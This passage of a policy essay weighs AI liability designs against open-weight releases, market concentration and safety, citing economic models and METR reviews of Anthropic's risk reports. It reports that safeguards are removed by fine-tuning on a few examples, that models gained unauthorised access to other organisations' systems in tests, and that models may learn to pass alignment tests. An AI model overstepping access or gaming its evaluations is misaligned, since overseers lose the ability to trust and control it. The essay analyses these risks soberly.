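| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |

The overall market fell by the same amount each time, but different companies lost the most. Taboga reads R1 as a sign that developers might need far fewer chips, which led investors to sell Nvidia. Kimi K3 was priced at $15 per million output tokens, much closer to its closed rivals, so investors mainly saw it as one more good supplier. Zhipu and MiniMax sold similar models and had little other business. Alibaba also publishes open models, but it has a cloud business, shops and many existing customers. Futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 1.8 and 5.0 per cent, but few people trade them, so their prices may not mean much.

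Taboga does not claim that the releases caused these changes. Both releases came during earnings seasons, and the second coincided with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares. Still, a drop of 35 per cent in three days is hard to attribute to general market news.

If this reading is right, open models have a mixed effect on concentration. They hold down the leaders' prices, but they can ruin independent developers and leave large, diversified companies in place. Deterring open release might protect some independent developers from competition with free models, but it would also take away the main way that companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax have attracted users.

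### When requiring openness backfires

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a related problem. An established developer sets a high or low fee for its AI model and decides how open to make it, from publishing some documentation to releasing the weights. A business customer adapts the AI model for an application. In a second period, a rival offers another AI model, and the customer can switch.

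Openness makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt, but some of what it publishes also helps the customer adapt the rival's model. Meanwhile, the customer gains experience with the first model that is no use with the second. When both developers charge the same fee in the second period, the customer stays if

*k* × *Q* ≥ *η*

*Q* is the amount of adaptation in the first period, *k* is how much the resulting experience helps, and *η* is the model's openness.

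If experience helps little, the developer charges the high fee, opens its model fully and lets the customer leave. If experience helps somewhat more, the developer still charges the high fee but makes the model less open to keep the customer. If experience helps a lot, the developer charges the low fee, because a customer that uses the model heavily will learn enough to stay even when the model is fairly open.

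A law requiring full openness can remove a developer's reason to charge the low fee. In one of Xu and colleagues' numerical examples, the developer can charge 2.5 or 0.5, and full openness is 1.5. If *k* is 0.26, their equations imply that the developer charges 0.5 and chooses openness of 1.41. If the law requires 1.5, the developer can no longer keep the customer, so it charges 2.5 before the customer leaves. Adaptation in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Total welfare, which includes companies' profits and users' benefits, falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by only 8.4 in the second, when the rival's model has become cheaper to adapt.

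Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". In this example, the trap depends on a narrow range of values. If *k* is 0.25 instead, the same law raises total welfare by about 9. The trap can also disappear when customers can reuse their experience with a rival's model. DoorDash can switch models easily, which suggests that such reuse may be common.

Liability for open release would push developers towards less openness. If it pushed *η* to zero, the established developer would always meet the condition for keeping its customer. This supports the concern that deterring open release protects the leading developers. But the model leaves out liability itself and research into better models, and its basic version assumes that a rival appears whatever the developer does.

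### Four designs compared

The leading closed developers would probably stay in business under any of the usual liability designs, but the number of remaining challengers would depend on the design.

Ordinary negligence would change the least, because it already applies. Its main burden is legal uncertainty, which is harder on a company with one product and a small legal team. A bad verdict might put a challenger out of business, and courts might treat the leading developers' expensive safety practices as the standard for everyone. Even so, the number of frontier developers would depend far more on computing costs than on negligence law.

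The effect of a safe harbour depends on what it requires. Most challengers could afford a standard outside test costing $1 million, and passing it could reassure their investors. Requiring embedded evaluators and a large compliance department would mostly favour the leading developers, and requiring developers to monitor every user would exclude open weights. Whatever its terms, a safe harbour is unlikely to create many new frontier developers. The number of vaccine makers kept falling after Congress limited their liability, because a new factory cost as much as before.

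Strict liability above a size threshold would probably leave the same companies in the lead, with fewer American challengers. The ARCH Act could make one frontier developer pay for another's mistakes, so a company like Meta would be reluctant to let a poorly funded developer build on its weights. Some challengers would cross the threshold anyway because they have little to lose, so the number of developers might fall less than the law's supporters or critics expect.

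Compulsory insurance would keep out companies that couldn't pay for the harm they caused, but at high levels of cover it would probably reduce the number of developers more than any other design. The Texas rule mainly drove out the worst small drillers, but insurers know much less about AI developers and might also turn away careful ones. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). If the law required full cover from outside insurers, even the leaders might be unable to comply. If it let companies count their own assets instead, the leaders could comply at once, while challengers would have to look for policies that might not exist. Requiring around $1 billion of cover would be much less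 damaging. At the average premium, it would cost a challenger with $300 million in revenue about 3.5 per cent of that revenue, which probably wouldn't decide whether the company kept competing.

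## What the changes would mean for safety

Heavier liability could make developers more careful, but it could also reduce the number of open releases and frontier developers, and push users towards models from countries with weaker rules. Each of these changes affects several kinds of danger. Misuse is deliberate harm, such as an attack on a hospital's computers. An accident is an error, such as a chatbot recommending the wrong dose of a drug. Loss of control means an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it. Concentration of power means a few companies or governments control the most capable systems.

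The table gives the likely effect of each change.

| Change | Misuse | Accidents | Loss of control | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More care on each model | Less | Fewer | Somewhat less likely | Little change |
| Fewer or later open releases | Less, unless an equally capable model is already available | Fewer from modified copies | Unclear | More |
| Fewer frontier developers | Little change | Fewer models to inspect, but each flaw reaches more people | Less likely if the leaders slow down | More |
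| More use of models from places with weaker rules | Little change, since attackers can already use them | More | Unclear | Some power moves abroad |

### More care on each model

The clearest benefit of liability would be that developers take more care, though how much more is uncertain. Medical devices launched during litigation seem to have been safer, but accidents in old aircraft fell after their makers' liability ended. Developers would also concentrate on the harms most likely to lead to lawsuits. A company that expects to be sued over its chatbot's medical advice will test that advice. It has less reason to study whether a future model might resist being shut down, because that danger may not lead to a lawsuit until after a catastrophe.

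Publishers of open weights have to take most of their precautions before release. One is to fine-tune the model privately for harmful tasks, to find out what an attacker could make it do. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer was known to have reported such tests before release. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks but presented no comparable tests. Negligence law could make these tests more common.

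Publishers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and later training has less to bring back. Safety training, by contrast, usually teaches a finished model to refuse harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has, so a little more training can bring those abilities back.

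*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that filtering text on biological hazards out of the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to learning that material through fine-tuning than safeguards added after training did. The best methods for making a trained model "unlearn" something withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the weights.

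A determined attacker could still get around filtering by training the model on the missing texts or supplying them in a prompt. Filtering probably also works less well against hacking, because much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also useful for writing and repairing it. But if filtering became standard practice for biology, a court could find a publisher careless for skipping it, which would give negligence law more influence over open weights than it has now.

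### How open weights change the risk of misuse

Safeguards added after training remain easy to remove. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse techniques designed to resist tampering. Attackers can also download models whose safeguards have already been removed. Özcan and colleagues found thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open models on Hugging Face, including hundreds based on gpt-oss.

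*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Zhipu and the safety organisation Concordia AI, adds that the largest models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of frontier open weights to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. A criminal with one ordinary computer might have to use a smaller model or pay a host, which could refuse.

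*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open weights would leave a similar weakness in closed models. Researchers removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's own service. Rules that covered only open weights would miss part of the problem. But OpenAI could screen the examples customers submit or change the service for everyone. The same attack worked on Llama 2, and Meta could take neither step for downloaded copies.

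Accidents are also harder to correct in open models, partly because a hospital that bought a scheduling tool, for example, might not know which model it contained.

### Time to prepare

A publisher cannot recall weights once they are released, so much of the benefit of withholding them comes from delay. Software makers with access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview had roughly five months to look for flaws in their own products and repair them before an open Zhipu model came close to matching its hacking ability. A hospital that installed the repairs promptly would be safer when the open model arrived, but one that updated its computers once a year might gain nothing.

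The delay lasts only until another publisher, perhaps a Chinese one, releases an equivalent model, and some preparations take much longer than a few months. Özcan and colleagues recommend national teams to detect and respond to AI-enabled attacks, joint exercises between countries, and tighter controls on laboratory equipment and the ingredients of biological weapons. They also want DNA synthesis companies to screen orders more rigorously. A short delay would do little to help a country unless it had begun this work before the dangerous model appeared.

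### What open models add to safety

Outside researchers need access to weights for some of the most useful safety work, including parts of interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Such work can also help closed developers. With the ten-example attack, for instance, researchers demonstrated the same weakness in an open model and a closed one. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that closed developers frequently adopt techniques and safety practices developed on open models. The *Deep Ignorance* team worked at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, not at a frontier developer.

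Researchers also don't need the developer's permission to test an open model. If they find that it behaves worse than the developer claimed, they can publish the evidence, and others can repeat the test. The developer of a closed model can withdraw access or insist on reading the results first.

Tse and colleagues note that defenders can also adapt an open model and run it on their own computers to look for weaknesses or respond to an attack. A hospital could investigate a break-in this way without sending patients' records to another company, and could keep working if its usual AI supplier was unavailable. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

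The evidence that people can remove safeguards is better than the evidence on how much harm open models have caused or prevented. Researchers can measure how many examples it takes to undo a safeguard, but they have no count of the attacks that open models helped to stop. Zhipu also has a commercial interest in the benefits its framework lists. Still, the research benefits are real, and researchers would keep many of them if release were delayed, because a slightly older model is often good enough. The main exception is research on problems that appear only in the most capable models, which may include loss of control.

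It is unclear whether open release itself makes loss of control more likely. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their analysis of open weights because they saw no substantial evidence that open release increases the risk. Nobody could shut down every copy of an open model that went out of control, but outside researchers would have a better chance of finding the problem early.

### Tiered release

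In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose making access depend on how dangerous a model is and how well its developer has shown that it is safe. Most models could remain open to everyone. For a more dangerous model with clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment, without obtaining its weights. Developers would not release a model if no level of access was safe enough.

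The proposal responds to large differences between developers. When the report appeared in July 2025, Meta had a safety framework but had published no assessment of its Llama 4 models against it. Mistral had published rules for filtering users' requests, but no tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic had added protections to Claude Opus 4 because the model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index, was free to download with few restrictions. A general index doesn't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but outsiders couldn't tell without a common test.

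Verified access would preserve more research than a ban, but it would be less secure than a closed model because a single approved researcher could leak the weights and in effect make the model open. The sandbox avoids that danger but rules out some experiments and costs the developer money to run. Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to develop the tests and thresholds for each tier, and they accept that the most advanced models might eventually be too dangerous for any tier.

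Liability could encourage tiered release if courts or a safe harbour gave publishers credit for choosing the right tier. It would work badly if the law treated release to 50 approved laboratories the same as release to anyone in the world. The proposal would also have less effect if users moved to publishers in countries that did not adopt it. In 2025 China's rules for generative AI covered both open and closed models, but they focused more on controlling content and protecting users' rights than on testing for dangerous abilities. The framework that Zhipu helped write in November 2026 suggests that at least one Chinese publisher now takes such tests more seriously, although the framework is voluntary.

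### Would fewer developers race less?

A common safety argument for having fewer frontier developers is that rivals cut corners to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

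A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team gives up a little safety, its chance of winning rises by 1/*µ* times that amount. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has only made a disaster more likely. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

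*s* × *e* / *µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose safety of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, so the risk is 80 per cent. Reducing enmity (*e*) to 0.5 lowers the risk to zero with two teams and to 60 per cent with five.

Having fewer teams isn't always safer. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the greatest risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be a weak one. When capability matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams can therefore lower the risk. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

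In a third version, every team knows every other team's capability. The leader then needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the team in second place, and its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 whether there are two weaker teams or ten. Liability rules would probably remove challengers just below the frontier rather than the leaders. If the leaders already ignore those challengers, losing them would not slow the race.

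The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one winner and one chance of disaster, whereas real developers release many AI models and can learn from smaller accidents. The model also leaves out customers, regulators and courts. But it gives a clear reason to worry about close competition between the leaders, and to think that agreements between them could improve safety more than the loss of a distant rival would.

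Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a more favourable view of competition. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply to Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate who had cited Anthropic's vast computing contracts and its decision to drop earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a developer raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He says this works much better if the developer is at the frontier. His argument gives a careful company a reason to stay in the race, but the company's spending on computing can also push rivals to move faster.

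With fewer competitors, the remaining developers would also face less outside pressure. A bank that distrusts one developer can buy from another, and an engineer who thinks a company is reckless can take a job elsewhere. If only two developers were left, both would have fewer alternatives, and governments that relied on those developers might hesitate to punish either. A single flaw could also affect far more people, though the developer of a closed model could correct it for all of them at once.

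Inspectors could watch two or three developers more easily than twenty, but this would help only if governments inspected them. The developers would gain power whether or not they were inspected.

### Harm that liability cannot reach

Kierans and colleagues compare frontier AI to nuclear energy because both could cause more damage than the whole industry could pay for. Anthropic's cash would cover about 13 per cent of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, and a challenger with 300 million dollars could pay 0.03 per cent. Firms that can't pay for the damage they cause have less reason to take care, which is a safety argument for a more concentrated industry. However, even the richest developer would bear only a small part of the worst losses.

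Liability rules also have trouble addressing danger inside a laboratory. In July 2026, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. For misalignment that Anthropic already knows about or that appears only in particular situations, the report considers catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from the company's own use. A liability rule that delayed a model's release would not remove the risk from internal use, and it could lengthen the period in which only the developer's staff used the model.

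Some harm from inside a laboratory does reach outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Victims of such a break-in could sue for negligence, but outsiders may not know of the danger beforehand. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers could spend long periods using AI to help build its successors, with less and less human oversight and without regulators' knowledge.

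Other harm is hard to trace or has no obvious victim. The provider of a closed model can put a hidden watermark in the pictures or text the model generates, but anyone running an open model can remove it. If someone used an open model to flood an election with false stories, voters would probably never learn which model it was. Even if they did, few could prove an injury that a court would compensate. Concentrated power can likewise harm a whole society without giving any one person a legal claim.

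Proposals for licences, audits and release rules are meant to fill these gaps by acting before harm occurs. A licensing authority can refuse a dangerous project even if its owner could never pay for the damage. An auditor can examine models that the public cannot use. A release rule can require stricter tests for open weights, as Tse and colleagues recommend, because the publisher cannot add controls after release.

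These measures can also make liability work better. Kierans and colleagues want developers to document the risks they found and why they accepted them. This record would help a court decide whether a developer had been careless, and would protect careful developers. They also suggest that a federal body could certify developers with good practices, whose liability would then be capped. But they cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance had hidden what the researchers called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. An AI developer could likewise complete every required form but avoid the most worrying test.

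### Judging the risk from outside

A licence or audit is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

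The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An insurer or a judge who read only the public report would have thought too highly of that monitoring. Publishing the model's weights would not have solved this, because nobody can tell from weights how well a company monitors its own systems.

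METR got much more access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Competition can thus make a developer less open about its risks. The racing model gives this caution some support, because its teams generally take more risks when they know more about one another. A government inspector who could see the evidence without passing it to rivals would avoid that problem, but the public would have to trust the inspector.

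People who see the same evidence can also disagree about what it means. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If a law made developers stop at such a threshold, someone would have to decide whether a model had crossed it.

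Better access alone will not settle whether a model is safe, because the tests are falling behind the models. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do without harder ones. Tests of whether a model would try to escape human control are even less developed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that no settled method exists, and that a good score on a company's alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had run every promised test and still not know whether the model was safe.

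This uncertainty tends to help the developer in court and hurt it before a regulator, because a court requires the victim to prove the case, while a regulator can require the developer to prove that its model is safe enough. Uncertainty is also a stronger reason to delay an open release than a closed one, because a regulator can reverse its approval of a closed model, whereas it cannot recall published weights. But if no developer can yet prove that its best model is safe, a strict demand for proof would block closed releases too. The developers' own staff would keep using those models unless the rule also covered internal use.
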